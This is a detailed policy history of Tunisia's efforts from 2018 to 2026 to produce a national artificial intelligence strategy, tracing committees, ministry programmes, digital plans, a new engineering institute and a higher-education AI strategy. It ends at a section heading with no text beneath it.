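# Tunisia's national artificial intelligence strategy since 2018

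## What did Tunisia start in 2018, and who was behind it?

In April 2018 Tunisia's research authorities began work on a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). They started with two new committees, a proposed method for writing the strategy, and an afternoon workshop at an engineering school in Tunis where people could discuss the method. The strategy was due to be published in early 2019, but *Nvidia Opens AI Innovation Center in Tunisia* (Kassouwi, 2024) still described the government as working towards one.

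A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's aims for AI and the measures, bodies and money meant to achieve them. In *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, the Canada-based policy researcher Dutton (2018) found that governments gave very different weight to scientific research, training, adoption by firms and ministries, ethics, regulation and data infrastructure. Canada's strategy, the first by Dutton's count, was a five-year, C$125 million plan devoted almost entirely to research and talent, while Italy's white paper covered only AI in public administration. When Dutton added Tunisia to the overview in July 2018, Kenya was the only other African country in it, and both were still preparing their strategies.

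Accounts of Tunisian AI policy often treat a promised document as one that exists. Five states are worth keeping apart.

| State | What has happened | Tunisia's AI strategy in July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | An authority has said that it will produce the document | Yes |
| Drafted | Writers have produced a text, finished or not | No sign of a draft; working groups were still forming |
| Presented | Officials have shown or described the contents to an audience | No; the April workshop covered only the method for writing it |
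| Approved | A body with the power to adopt the document has adopted it | No |
| Published | Anyone can read the full text | No; expected in the first quarter of 2019 |

Governments do not always follow these steps in order. In July 2018, for instance, Germany's cabinet published a paper on the goals of its AI strategy, months before the strategy was due. A minister can also present a plan that the government never releases.

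### The ministry, its agency and the UNESCO Chair

The project belonged to the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research, which writes and carries out policy for universities and public research. The ministry accounted for 67 per cent of public research money, according to *Specific Support to Tunisia*, a background report for the European Commission (Dani and Mahieu, 2018). It had much less influence outside research. The Ministry of Industry supervised innovation and technology policy, and the two ministries had overlapping missions and a long history of complaints about poor coordination. A third ministry, for development and international cooperation, coordinated the five-year development plan, which sets the direction for every public policy with an economic or social effect. The advisory councils that might have coordinated the ministries had mostly stopped working after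 the 2011 revolution.

So the research ministry could start a national AI strategy and steer laboratories and grants towards it. But any part of the strategy that dealt with industry, public services or government data would need the agreement of ministries it did not control.

Within the ministry, the initiative came from the Secretary of State for Research, a junior member of government attached to the minister. Khalil Amiri, a member of the Ennahdha party, held that office. His full title, according to a conference programme in the Tunisian magazine Leaders, was secretary of state to the higher education ministry, in charge of scientific research. The official launch text mentions the office but not his name. However, Amiri wrote *How EU is backing Tunisia's ambition to become Silicon Valley* as secretary of state. The country's start-up bill was then awaiting a vote in parliament, so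 the essay dates from shortly before the AI launch.

Amiri's main project was a broader research strategy running to 2022, meant to make Tunisia a regional centre for science and a base for start-ups. AI was not among the ministry's research priorities for 2017–2022 as Dani and Mahieu list them, though these included smart cities, the internet of things, information security and nanotechnology under the heading of digital and industrial transition. The 2018 project therefore added AI to a research agenda that the ministry had settled only the summer before.

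Two other bodies organised the launch. One was the National Agency for Scientific Research Promotion (ANPR, from its French initials), which was created in 2008 and works under the ministry with its own administration and budget. It carries out policy set by the ministry by helping to run national research programmes, supervising the offices that bring university inventions to market, and managing project money when researchers ask it to.

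The other organiser was the UNESCO Chair on Science, Technology and Innovation Policy. A UNESCO Chair is a university programme, not an office of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. It operates under an agreement with UNESCO and runs for an initial four years, according to UNESCO Chair Salerno's *Unitwin/Unesco chairs*. UNESCO (2023) dates the Tunisian chair to 2016 and lists the École Nationale d'Ingénieurs de Tunis (ENIT), a state engineering school, as its host and Jelel Ezzine as its holder.

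Ezzine is a professor of systems theory and control who had also been the ministry's director general of international cooperation, according to World Science Forum's *Prof. Jelel Ezzine* (2017). The proposal for the chair, Ecole Nationale d'Ingénieurs de Tunis' *Institutional DATA* (2015), aimed to train people in science policy, improve the links between research and the economy, and connect Tunisia to regional and international networks. None of these aims was specific to AI.

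### From two committees to one afternoon

The main record of the launch is a short announcement, ANPR's *National AI Strategy* (2018), written before the workshop. According to ANPR, the Secretary of State first set up a Task Force, which would supervise the work, and a Steering Committee, whose job was to propose a methodology and action plan for writing the strategy. ANPR does not name the members of either body. Kenya's government, by contrast, had formally unveiled an 11-person task force on AI and blockchain that spring, chaired by Bitange Ndemo, a former senior official.

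The workshop, titled "National AI Strategy: Unlocking Tunisia's capabilities potential", followed on 20 April 2018 in ENIT's Mokhtar Latiri amphitheatre. The programme began at 3 p.m. with an address by the Secretary of State, followed by a 45-minute plenary talk by Fakhri Karray of the University of Waterloo in Canada, a half-hour presentation by Ezzine on the framework, methodology and action plan, and an open discussion. Since the Steering Committee had proposed that framework, Ezzine very probably sat on the committee or led it, though ANPR does not state this.

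Dutton confirms that the workshop launched the process but does not report what was discussed. On 9 September 2018, nearly five months after the workshop, the page on ANPR's website still described it as upcoming and had no summary, slides or list of participants. The page did not mention a second workshop either. The next step on record came in July, when Dutton reported that the Task Force was setting up working groups, organised by theme and representing different interests, to help choose priority areas and policies.

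Sources disagree about who created the Task Force. GISWatch's *An artificial intelligence revolution in public finance management in Tunisia* (2019), a chapter in a civil-society survey, credits the UNESCO Chair and ANPR. But it cites Dutton, who credits the Secretary of State with the Task Force and the chair and the agency only with the workshop. ANPR also credits the Secretary of State, though it had every reason to mention its own part. GISWatch seems to have mistaken the workshop's hosts for the Task Force's founders. The difference matters a little because a task force created by a member of the government has some political authority, much more than one created by a university chair.

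GISWatch also claims that the government's development plan for 2016–2020 already set out a vision for AI, two years before the 2018 launch. If so, the launch followed up on an existing commitment at the highest level of Tunisian planning. The support for this claim is thin, because GISWatch cites a World Bank information document about a project for start-ups and small firms rather than the plan itself. ANPR's launch text mentions no earlier vision, which would be an odd omission for officials trying to show that the country was serious. The research priorities that the ministry published in August 2017, a year into the plan, also leave out AI. The plan may still refer to AI in passing, but a "vision" is a much larger claim and should be treated as unproven.

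### The argument for having a strategy

ANPR argues that AI will be one of the main engines of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a common label for the current wave of digital technology, and will break up the established model of economic development. It describes a race already under way, with the United States and China in the lead, Japan, Britain and Germany next, and other countries further behind according to their readiness, capabilities and political engagement. In its view, the winner will rule, close followers will have some say, and a laggard will be "relegated at best to a consumer role". ANPR concludes that Tunisia must join the race and secure a "respectable place".

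The text relies for authority on Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Dutton points out that people usually quote this without its context. Putin was answering a question from students in September 2017, and he went on to say that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its know-how if it came to lead. ANPR does not include Russia in its list of leaders.

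The larger weakness in the launch text is the inference that a country that is not a leader in AI must be "a mere consumer". Several governments in Dutton's survey built their plans around using AI well. Finland wanted to be among the best in the world at applying it, and the United Arab Emirates wanted it mainly to make government more efficient. For Tunisia, with about 11.5 million people and strained public finances, using AI well was arguably a more realistic aim than becoming one of the leaders, but that option does not appear in the launch text.

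ANPR has a point about dependence, because a country with no researchers or firms of its own in a field has little influence over what it buys. But that is an argument for building certain skills, and it holds regardless of who wins.

The aims listed after the race for position fit rather awkwardly with it. ANPR calls AI a lever of "sustainable and equitable development". The 2015 proposal for Ezzine's chair similarly refers to an "equitable sustainable knowledge society", so the language may well have come from the chair. ANPR also promises, in half a sentence, not to forget the ethical challenges, but names no body or measure to address them. Dutton's entry gives the primary goal as an AI "ecosystem" (researchers, firms and investors who work with one another) that would serve development and also create jobs. Neither text explains how a race for position would produce fairness between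 regions or classes.

The launch text left out a better argument from Tunisia's own situation. The country trained many more graduates than its economy could use. According to Dani and Mahieu, graduate unemployment was 31 per cent in 2017, compared with roughly 15 per cent for the whole workforce. Yet Tunisian scientists published a lot for a country of its size. The Ecole Nationale d'Ingénieurs de Tunis had blamed this "Tunisian Paradox" on years of policy that failed to match what universities produced with what industry could absorb.

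Ezzine made a similar complaint about AI at a 2020 webinar. According to Managers' *Le rôle de la recherche scientifique* (2020), Ezzine said that Tunisia had more than 20,000 researchers and a respectable output, but that nobody gave this work a mission, so researchers worked mostly for their own careers. Small firms could not afford research, and universities and industry had little contact. A strategy that gave researchers problems to solve and firms a way to pay for the solutions would have been worth having even without a race.

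### How much foreign help there was

Foreign involvement in the launch was slight, although the UNESCO name and a speaker from Canada made it look international. The UNESCO chair was based at a Tunisian school and led by a Tunisian professor, and ANPR's announcement mentions no UNESCO money, staff or advice. Karray gave a talk, and the programme lists the University of Waterloo only as Karray's employer. ANPR gives no budget for the project and names no donor.

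The European Union was a partner of Tunisian research at the time. Tunisia had been associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme, since January 2016, and Amiri called the EU the country's leading source of international research funding. In 2018 the European Commission was also providing expert advice on Tunisia's research and innovation system, and Dani and Mahieu wrote their report as part of that work. The advice covered the governance and funding of research in general, so it does not count as support for the AI strategy.

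Tunisia's 2018 project was domestic, run by a secretary of state, a public agency and a professor, with no visible funding of its own. There is no record of a foreign partnership like the one Mexico had in the same months. According to Dutton, the British Embassy commissioned a white paper laying the foundations for a Mexican AI strategy, and a British government fund paid for it. Two outside organisations, Oxford Insights and C Minds, developed the paper with the Mexican government after more than 60 interviews.

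### The date

ANPR's announcement sets no deadline, but Dutton's July 2018 entry lists the strategy as scheduled for publication in the first quarter of 2019. Seixas (2019) repeated this date in nearly the same words in *AI Ethical Guidance*, a talk for the International Telecommunication Union in Tunis, so the talk is weak as independent confirmation. Seixas added that the strategy was "initially" scheduled for that quarter, which had ended about three weeks before the talk in late April.

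The timetable seemed ambitious but not unreasonable. The ministry had recently completed a similar project in nine months, opening a national consultation on research priorities in November 2016, hearing from about 2,000 people and publishing the result in August 2017. But those priorities lay within the ministry's own field, and as Dani and Mahieu noted, the document had no quantitative targets. Finland gave its steering group almost two years to answer a much narrower question about how to apply AI, and received two interim reports. Tunisia's Task Force was still assembling its working groups in July 2018, which left it a little over eight months to choose priorities, write the strategy and win over the other ministries.

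## Was the 2018 strategy ever published, and who took up the work?

No strategy had appeared by the end of the first quarter of 2019. No draft, interim report or official explanation of the delay has been found in French, English or Arabic, though one may have been written. Meanwhile, the work moved to other parts of the government. The industry ministry started its own AI programme, the German government's development agency joined in, and in 2022 four ministers signed an agreement about a national strategy, though none had yet been published.

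Political turmoil can explain only part of the gap. Youssef Chahed was head of government both when the project began and when the deadline passed, so a change of government cannot account for the missed date. Later turmoil may help explain why nobody finished the strategy afterward. Three new heads of government took office between February 2020 and October 2021, and in July 2021 President Kais Saied dismissed one of them and suspended parliament. The project had two committees and no visible budget, which left it poorly placed to survive these changes.

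The best sign that the project had lapsed comes from Jelel Ezzine, who presented its method at the 2018 workshop. In July 2020 the industry ministry and an innovation project called Innov'i – EU4Innovation held a webinar on AI and economic recovery from Covid-19. ActuIA listed Ezzine among the speakers as an advisory board member of UNESCO's science report, with no mention of a role in a national strategy. According to Managers (2020), Ezzine said that Tunisia had brilliant people but lacked commitment, regretted the shortage of specialists in ethics, governance and public policy, and urged the government to launch a targeted strategy to help scientists become entrepreneurs. Ezzine would probably not have spoken this way if the project's own strategy had been close to completion.

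### How a workshop notice came to count as a strategy

Foreign trackers kept Tunisia on their lists for years on very little evidence. Dutton's 2018 overview recorded the early-2019 date, and others copied it. *50 National AI Strategies* (2020), a survey by the education research firm HolonIQ, repeats Dutton's entry almost word for word, so in February 2020 it still listed the Tunisian strategy as "currently scheduled" for a quarter that had ended almost a year earlier. The survey counts Tunisia among fifty countries with a strategy, but the list is loose and includes South Africa, which HolonIQ itself says had no specific AI strategy. HolonIQ provides download links for many of the other countries' documents but none for Tunisia.

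Kung (2020) was more careful in *Building an AI World*, a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Kung separated published strategies from those in development, placed Tunisia in the second group, and noted that nothing had changed since the survey's first edition in November 2018. Kung said the same only of Kenya and New Zealand. Italy, Poland and Uruguay, also in the second group, had all put drafts out for public consultation by January 2020. For Tunisia, Kung's only source was the notice for the April 2018 workshop.

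The heading of that notice begins with "National AI Strategy", which is part of the workshop's title but looks like the title of a document. A GISWatch footnote lists the page as a 2018 publication by ANPR called "National Artificial Intelligence Strategy". GISWatch cites it to support a sentence about corruption risks in the public finance system, a subject the notice never mentions. A reader who saw only the footnote would reasonably conclude that Tunisia published its strategy in 2018.

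The Arab Reform Initiative's *AI in the national*, a later study of Arab countries' strategies, left Tunisia's document out of its dataset "as it is only a methodology and action plan". The decision was sound, but the study gives no title or link for the document. ANPR's notice uses the same two terms for what the Steering Committee was meant to devise, so the study's source was probably the notice. The Steering Committee's paper may instead have reached someone outside Tunisia, in which case it would be the only known written product of the 2018 project. The study is too careless to settle the matter, since it also excludes Saudi Arabia's plan for being only a web page and then analyses that plan alongside the others.

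### The industry ministry's programme

By the summer of 2019 the Ministry of Industry was running AI activities of its own. Kais Mejri, its director general of innovation and technological development, was its main spokesman on the subject. Managers reported that Mejri spoke at a lunch debate for alumni of the business school IHEC and promised that a national AI strategy would come out the following June. He said the ministry was consulting companies, public bodies and researchers so that the strategy would meet everyone's needs. The article does not mention the research ministry or its Task Force. It is undated, but the ministry's name in it fits 2019 or 2020. No strategy is known to have appeared in June of either year.

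Mejri's other plans were more concrete. In November 2019 he wrote in the business magazine L'Économiste Maghrébin that 2020 would be Tunisia's year of AI and that the ministry would soon call for AI projects under the National Research and Innovation Programme (PNRI). The programme paid 80 per cent of the cost of a company's research project if the company worked with a public laboratory. The article gives the ceiling as "200 mdt", almost certainly 200,000 dinars (about US$70,000 at the time), since 200 million would be implausibly large for a single project. The ministry had already funded a system for monitoring crop irrigation around Mornag with AI, connected sensors and cloud computing. Mejri also announced a robotics contest and two events with InstaDeep, an AI company with Tunisian roots. There is no public record of which AI projects, if any, won money under the new calls.

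Mejri cited an index by the British consultancy Oxford Insights to argue that Tunisia could become an AI hub for Africa and the Middle East. The index ranked Tunisia 54th of 194 countries and territories in 2019 for readiness to use AI in public services, and second in Africa after Kenya. The Arab Reform Initiative reports that Tunisia then fell to 69th in 2020 and 77th in 2021. Oxford Insights changed its indicators over those years, which may explain the fall as much as anything that happened in Tunisia.

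The ministry also surveyed 1,000 senior officials about AI. L'Économiste Maghrébin (2020) reported that 88 per cent considered it a priority for the government to adopt a national AI strategy. This is probably weak evidence of pressure from within the state, because most respondents seem to have agreed with whatever the ministry put to them. Between 87 and 91 per cent also favoured support for start-ups, support for research, a dedicated fund, better public services and the management of ethical risks. The answer on data is more informative, as only half thought that their own administration had enough of it for AI projects.

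The fullest list of what the ministry did is in a database of AI policies kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One entry, with a start date of 2019, groups the ministry's AI "use cases" in the public sector, some of which are training. InstaDeep and the ministry began a campaign in August 2019 to teach 10,000 officials about AI over three years. A second item, #AI4Leaders, has little more than a name and a category (education in science and technology), with no details of who taught it, who attended or when it took place.

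The rest are software projects that the ministry launched with GIZ, the German development agency:

- a tool to recognise typed Arabic and turn the records of parliament's deliberations, back to its creation, into a searchable text database
- a system to transcribe parliamentary debates in Tunisian dialect
- chatbots for the customs office, the trade registry, the industrial promotion agency, the industry upgrade programme and the PNRI.

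These projects were sensible for a country with modest means, and much closer to the everyday work of government than the 2018 talk of a race. But the entry reports only their launch by the ministry, not any results. The transcription system was meant to record parliamentary debates, which stopped when Saied suspended parliament.

The OECD entry lists the budget as "Less than 1M" a year without naming the currency, so the upper limit was roughly €300,000 if the unit is the dinar, or €1 million if it is the euro. This is a budget bracket, not a record of spending, and the entry confirms that nobody had evaluated the programme. The newer listing, OECD's *AI Use Cases in the Public Sector* (2025), marks the programme as active but drops the budget and the individual projects. It is weak evidence that the work was still going on.

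### The Tunisia AI Roadmap

The Tunisia AI Roadmap is the closest thing to a national strategy from these years. According to OECD's *Tunisia AI Roadmap* (2025), it states objectives and proposes an action plan for developing AI in the country. The database entry dates the roadmap from 2021 to 2025, though Tunisia's contact point added the entry only on 9 July 2025. The older listing of use cases, last updated in January 2024, already refers to a "Tunisia's AI Roadmap Report 2021". The ministry may have begun the work as early as 2019, as part of its plan to modernise Tunisian factories.

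Much of the roadmap is about persuasion. It aims to demystify AI, explain its pitfalls, and prepare people for changes in jobs and skills. It also calls for cloud and high-performance computing, policies on data and open data, public and private pilot projects, and projects that carry research into industry. These aims cover most of what a national strategy needs, but the OECD's summary doesn't include the deadlines, budgets, and body responsible for each measure that would turn them into a plan. The full roadmap may contain these details, but no public copy has been found.

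It is also unclear who wrote the plan. The entry names no individual writers and lists three responsible organisations: the Ministry of Industry, Mines and Energy, the PNRI and the High Authority for Public Procurement (HAICOP). The PNRI is a funding programme, so it is an unlikely author. HAICOP is a surprising name on a general AI plan, but it belongs to another roadmap from the same year, which aimed to help start-ups win public contracts. The OECD lists that roadmap separately, and whoever filled in the database may have mixed up the two. The industry ministry is therefore the most likely author.

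There is no evidence that any authority approved the roadmap. The OECD classes it as a non-binding guidance document and gives its status as "Inactive – initiative complete", which probably means only that its period had run out. Approval is normally recorded somewhere. *Tunisia's Digital Strategy 2021-2025* (2024), for example, records the ministerial meeting that approved the broader digital strategy in June 2022. The evidence shows only that the roadmap was drafted, though the reference to a 2021 report suggests that the ministry also presented it in some form.

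OECD's *AI initiatives from Tunisia* has four entries: the roadmap, the use cases, the procurement plan, and a draft change to intellectual property law that would protect algorithms. None is an approved national strategy. Tunisia's own contact point supplied the 2025 entries, so it is unlikely that such a strategy is missing only because the OECD didn't know about it.

### A new start in 2021 and an agreement in 2022

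In June 2021 Norman Schräpel, who directed GIZ's digital transformation programme in Tunisia, told a business forum that work on creating the country's AI strategy would begin the following week. GIZ would work with the ministries of industry and communication technologies, and invite companies and others in the field to contribute. According to Managers (2021), Schräpel wanted fairly concrete themes so that the result would be more than a nice presentation. He spoke of creating a strategy rather than finishing or revising one, and did not mention the research ministry that had started the 2018 project.

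Schräpel also argued that Tunisia lacked the means of China or the United States and should offer practical applications of AI instead of trying to compete in research. The 2018 launch text had not included this option. The change of purpose suited the two ministries involved, which dealt more with companies and networks than with laboratories.

The AI Hub, a partnership between the two ministries and GIZ, operated from The Dot, an innovation centre that opened in Tunis in June 2021. Its stated purpose was to support the development of the national AI strategy and ensure its implementation. Foreign money played a much larger part than in 2018. According to Tunisian Monitor Online, the European Union financed The Dot through the French agency Expertise France, Germany's development ministry financed it through GIZ, and a Tunisian foundation provided the premises. This funding for The Dot does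 not show how much, if anything, the donors spent on writing a strategy.

The AI Hub did provide access to computing power. In November 2021 InstaDeep (2021) announced that Tunisian start-ups, universities and researchers could apply to use one of its servers, with on-site help from its engineers. The server, an Nvidia machine with eight graphics processors, cost more than 500,000 dinars. One server could not meet the whole country's research needs, but few Tunisian organisations could have afforded even that. The server came from a private company and did not depend on the government having a strategy.

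The research ministry returned to the project in February 2022, when four ministers signed an agreement on the national AI strategy and its deployment plan: Nizar Ben Néji (communication technologies), Neila Nouira Gonji (industry), Samir Saïed (economy) and Moncef Boukthir (higher education). On paper, the agreement addressed the main weakness of the 2018 project, which had belonged to a ministry with little power over the others.

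According to Managers, the agreement aimed to use open data, set up a legal and ministerial framework for personal data, and define digital projects in fields such as health, education and the environment. All of this work was still to be done, so the ministers had more likely agreed to produce a strategy than approved a finished one. Managers mentions no budget, deadline, lead ministry or outside funder. GIZ is a plausible backer, given its work with two of the four ministries, but the account of the signing doesn't confirm this.

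No strategy, action plan or progress report from the agreement has surfaced. The agreement may have fed into later government work without producing a public text of its own. In a study of AI in education and research three years later, the Université Virtuelle de Tunis (2025), the state's online university, still called it imperative for Tunisia to define "une stratégie nationale claire et cohérente" (a clear and coherent national strategy). The university may have meant a strategy for education and research, but even that was something the higher education ministry had set out to write in 2018.

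## How did AI enter the Digital Tunisia plans, and what else was adopted by 2025?

As far as the public record shows, AI first appeared in Tunisia's digital plans in September 2020, in a list of technologies on which the country still had to take a position. By June 2022, a ministerial meeting had approved the plan, which had AI in the title of one of its eight parts. None of the AI strategies promised since 2018 had received such approval. But there is almost no record of AI projects resulting from the plan, and the most tangible results of these years came from higher education.

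### The digital plans

The Digital Tunisia plans are the government's multi-year programmes for networks, online public services and digital business. The communication technologies ministry runs them. In its performance plan for 2018, the ministry, then called the Ministère des Technologies de la Communication et de l'Economie Numérique, described its role as proposing policy for the sector and overseeing its execution.

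Digital Tunisia 2020, which covered the years from 2014, aimed to make the country a regional technology hub. DG Trésor (2018), the French treasury directorate, put its cost at 5.5 billion dinars (a little under €2 billion at the time), a third of it public money and the rest private. No AI project under this plan has come to light, though the plan may mention AI in passing. Much of the work was more basic, such as a project to bring coverage to "white zones", places without a usable network, which included 94 localities, 164 schools and about 180,000 people. According to Le Temps (2022), the government was still finishing that project in June 2022. AI joined the successor plan, which already had a long backlog. Tunisian Monitor Online's *Tunisia Digital Summit* reports that the minister had acknowledged that nearly half of Digital Tunisia 2020's projects were still to be done and had moved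 into the new plan.

*Kick Off Plan Quinquennal* (2020), a set of slides dated 21 September 2020, is an early outline of that successor. Its six themes include financial inclusion, investment, online administration and cybersecurity. Under "technological advance", officials promised to define a strategy for Tunisia's position on disruptive or emerging technologies, such as AI, blockchain (the shared-record technology behind cryptocurrencies) and quantum computing. Digital Tunisia 2020 had presumably not defined that position, since officials were still promising to do so in late 2020. The slides do not mention the research ministry's 2018 project or the AI programme that the industry ministry was already running.

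The new plan nominally began in 2021, but the government did not approve it until almost a year and a half into its five-year period. In *استبيان حول الاستراتيجية (الاستراتيجيات) الوطنية القائمة*, a questionnaire for the UN's economic commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), Tunisian officials entered "awaiting approval" in the field for the year of adoption. The ministry discussed the plan with companies and experts at the Elgazala technology park on 27 May 2022, and a ministerial meeting under the prime minister, Najla Bouden, approved it on 21 June.

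AI had become more prominent by then, but its role had narrowed. In the summary of *Tunisia's Digital Strategy 2021-2025*, the sixth of eight axes is titled "Data driven governance and development of AI solutions". Its one-sentence description is about using data to give the government dashboards for anticipating problems, making decisions and planning. It does not mention AI, and dashboards don't require it. The summary also omits the 2020 promise to work out a national position on new technologies, so AI had gone from a question of strategy to a tool for running the administration, which left out research, industry and regulation.

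Other accounts of this axis give AI more or less weight. Digital Watch's *Tunisia's National Digital Strategy 2021-2025* refers to emerging and disruptive technologies in general. The government document that Le Temps reported on in June 2022 mentioned making the most of databases, technology monitoring and AI. None of these versions gives an AI target, budget or deadline.

### What came of the plan

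The plan came with more than 80 projects. No public list of them has surfaced, so it is impossible to say how many concerned AI. The best evidence of what the ministry delivered is an account of Nizar Ben Neji's three years as minister, *Closing a Chapter with "Great" Achievements in the Tunisia's IT Sector* (2024), which appeared in October 2024. It runs to 25 numbered items. The main ones are:

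- a cybersecurity law, in force since September 2023, which created a national agency for the field
- a digital identity that Tunisians can use to sign documents and log in to public services, with 120,000 subscribers by August 2024
- a "cloud first" policy for public bodies, with eight Tunisian providers certified as sovereign hosts
- a platform through which ministries exchange data, which grew from 25 services in 2022 to 75 in 2023.

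The list includes no national AI strategy or AI project. The closest thing to an AI project is a pair of online consultation platforms whose operators used "advanced content analysis techniques" to process the answers. AI is mentioned only in the web address of an Italian news story, cited as evidence for a digital cooperation agreement that Ben Neji signed with Italy in June 2024. The list also omits the February 2022 agreement on an AI strategy, which Ben Neji had signed.

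The introduction to Ben Neji's list says that the achievements "include, but are not limited to" those that follow, so a small AI project could easily have been left out. But it would be strange to omit a finished national AI strategy while including a digital excellence award and the transfer of a business school to the ministry's supervision. Some of the listed items would help later AI work, since public services cannot do much with AI until ministries can share data and have somewhere to host it, but the ministry did not present them as AI measures.

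One official document, a progress report on the government's reforms released on 3 June 2022, contradicts this. According to Le Temps, it stated that a national AI strategy "a été mise en place" (had been put in place). The report came out less than four months after the four ministers signed their agreement, and the phrase probably refers to that agreement or to work under way.

Later evidence makes it very unlikely that the government had finished a strategy by 2022. Nahla Ben Amor, a computing professor who directs a research laboratory at the University of Tunis, concluded in the university's magazine, *Joussour* (2024), that none of the attempts had yet produced concrete results. These included the 2018 Task Force, an AI roadmap from April 2019, the 2022 agreement and the digital strategy. In November 2024 Ben Neji's successor, Sofiene Hemissi, told a forum of information officers in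 Hammamet that Tunisia planned to introduce an AI strategy, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Tunisia Announces New Digital Transformation and AI Strategy*. The minister would hardly have announced the strategy as new if the government had put it in place two years earlier.

To get round the delay, Ben Amor proposed regulating AI first and writing the full strategy afterwards. Rules would protect citizens sooner, and officials could learn from applying them. Tunisian companies also sell to Europe, so rules close to the European Union's would make their products easier to export. Ben Amor favoured the British model, in which existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors and a central body coordinates them. This would be difficult in practice, because Tunisia's ministries had been failing at that kind of coordination since 2018.

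The digital plan's last year brought 138 new projects for 2025 and 2026. On 16 September 2025, Prime Minister Sarah Zafrani chaired a ministerial council on digital transformation, which TechAfrica News' *Tunisia Accelerates Digital Transformation with 138 New Projects* (2025) describes as part of a push for an administration based on open data and AI. Of the 138 projects, 99 concerned administrative services. Another 18 covered AI, digital training, e-commerce and support for start-ups, according to Developing Telecoms' *Tunisia plans ambitious digital modernisation of government administration*. It is unknown how many of the 18 concerned AI.

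### An engineering institute that changed its name

The higher education ministry made more progress. In February 2024 the Council of Ministers, under Ahmed Hachani, then head of government, approved a draft decree to create a national institute of AI engineers. According to Managers, the institute would award a national engineering qualification in AI, with applications in the arts, heritage, the humanities and social sciences, transport, economics and management.

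Two months later the higher education minister, Moncef Boukthir, told a seminar in Tunis that the ministry was working to set up the country's first AI institute at the University of Tunis. It would open at the start of the next academic year if preparations went to plan. Tunisia and Britain held the seminar jointly on 16 and 17 April, and its recommendations were due to go to a Tunisian-British commission on higher education at the end of the month.

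According to allAfrica (2024), Boukthir also repeated Tunisia's call for an international agreement committing its signatories to the safe and positive use of AI, "without machines taking over from humans". No text of such an agreement has surfaced. The call was a diplomatic position and placed no duties on anyone in Tunisia.

The decree and Boukthir's speech almost certainly concerned the same institute. In the University of Tunis's magazine, Ben Amor attributes the plan for an "Institut National d'Ingénieurs en Intelligence Artificielle" to the university, and its name matches the one in the decree. The fields in the decree also match those that Jamel Belhadj, an electrical engineering professor there, set out as the university's AI priorities.

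The planned national institute opened as the Higher Institute of Digital Engineering (HIDE), with Belhadj as director. Belhadj had sketched an AI engineering degree with specialisms in data, industry, and the arts and humanities, and HIDE's *Academic Programs & Specializations* lists the same three. The founding decree would confirm the link and perhaps explain why "artificial intelligence" was dropped from the name, but no public copy has turned up. The December 2024 issue reports that the new institute had begun teaching, yet Ben Amor still describes the national institute as a project in the same issue, probably because it came out five months late.

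The ministry kept to Boukthir's date, and the first students enrolled on 2 September 2024. The five-year course is taught entirely in English, with two preparatory years followed by three of engineering. The institute was still active a year later, when HIDE advertised its students' projects at a technology fair in Tunis. Its first engineers should graduate in 2029. HIDE also promises research in its *Mission and Objectives*, but the four doctoral schools and ten research centres mentioned there seem to be the university's existing ones.

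Finding students may become harder because of two trends that a single institute can do little about. Ben Amor reports that the mathematics stream produced 17 per cent of Tunisia's school leavers with a baccalaureate in 2012 but 10 per cent in 2022, while the share from economics and management rose from 17 to 31 per cent. New doctorates in computing fell from about 200 a year to 150 between 2018 and 2022, as companies hired people who might otherwise have stayed in research.

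In 2024 the ministry also built an AI library platform called E-Learning Mentor, or ELM, after the Arabic word for knowledge. In April it announced that first tests had succeeded and that students, teachers and researchers would have free access from September, according to Managers' *Septembre prochain, les universités tunisiennes s'équipent d'une plate-forme d'IA 100% nationale* (2024). Managers' *Une IA souveraine pour aider les étudiants* (2024) reports that by June technicians had installed it at the state's Khawarizmi computing centre, where it ran on a new supercomputer. There are no public figures on how many people have used it.

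### A strategy for the universities

The most developed AI strategy of the period covered only higher education and research. The Virtual University of Tunis, the state's online university, led the work. Its expert committee drafted a first proposal, and the university held a one-day workshop on 10 April 2025 to discuss and validate a five-year strategy. Thirteen universities took part, according to L'Économiste maghrébin's *Mobilisation pour une stratégie tunisienne d'intégration de l'IA dans l'enseignement supérieur* (2025) and Webdo's *Cap on artificial intelligence in higher education* (2025). Ben Amor gives thirteen as the total number of universities.

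The workshop's concept note, Université Virtuelle de Tunis' *L'IA, Moteur de Transformation de l'Enseignement Supérieur et de la Recherche Scientifique* (2025), sets out six axes:

1. developing AI skills
2. supporting research and innovation in responsible AI
3. using AI tools in teaching and learning
4. speeding up the digital transformation of universities
5. promoting an ethical and inclusive approach
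6. governing AI across the sector.

Université Virtuelle de Tunis' *Programme du Workshop* (2025) begins with talks by researchers from Manouba and Imperial College London, then assigns separate groups one axis each to refine, with actions and indicators for measuring progress to be proposed. This was more practical than the 2018 workshop's single open discussion because each group had a text to correct. The organisers also promised a summary report, follow-up meetings and a steering committee.

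The proposal was accompanied by a longer study, Université Virtuelle de Tunis' *Étude prospective de l'intégration de l'IA dans l'enseignement supérieur* (2025), which argues that without a common plan, institutions would build the same tools twice, buy unsuitable technology and leave poorer regions behind. It also warns that relying only on foreign products such as ChatGPT could expose data. These risks are good reasons for universities to coordinate, and shared services like ELM would address several of them. The study's international comparison is less useful because it covers the United States, China, France, Canada and Singapore, which all have far more money for AI than Tunisia, but no African or Arab country.

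Le Temps reported on a national workshop that the university organised in La Marsa, near Tunis, for a strategy and five-year plan in the same field. Six preparatory seminars had identified needs, opportunities and risks, and the university had drafted a proposal and presented it to the sector. The higher education minister, Mondher Belaid, told the workshop that AI was a strategic lever for education, innovation and scientific independence. His statement shows political support, but there is no record of the ministry adopting the strategy, and no final version has appeared. Even if the participants approved every part of the proposal, a workshop cannot commit the ministry's budget. The study is, by its own description, preliminary input to a strategy still in preparation, so it cannot replace the final version.

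The university called its plan a "national strategy" for integrating AI into higher education and research because it would apply to universities throughout the country, but it was not Tunisia's national AI strategy. Le Temps wrote of "une stratégie nationale et d'un plan quinquennal" (a national strategy and a five-year plan) for AI in the sector, which could be misread as two documents, one of them covering the whole country. As in 2018, the higher education ministry could not decide matters that belonged to other ministries, such as how hospitals share patient data or what support companies receive. Those decisions needed a government-wide strategy, which the government did not present until August 2026.

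## What does the AI strategy for 2026–2030 contain, and has it been adopted?

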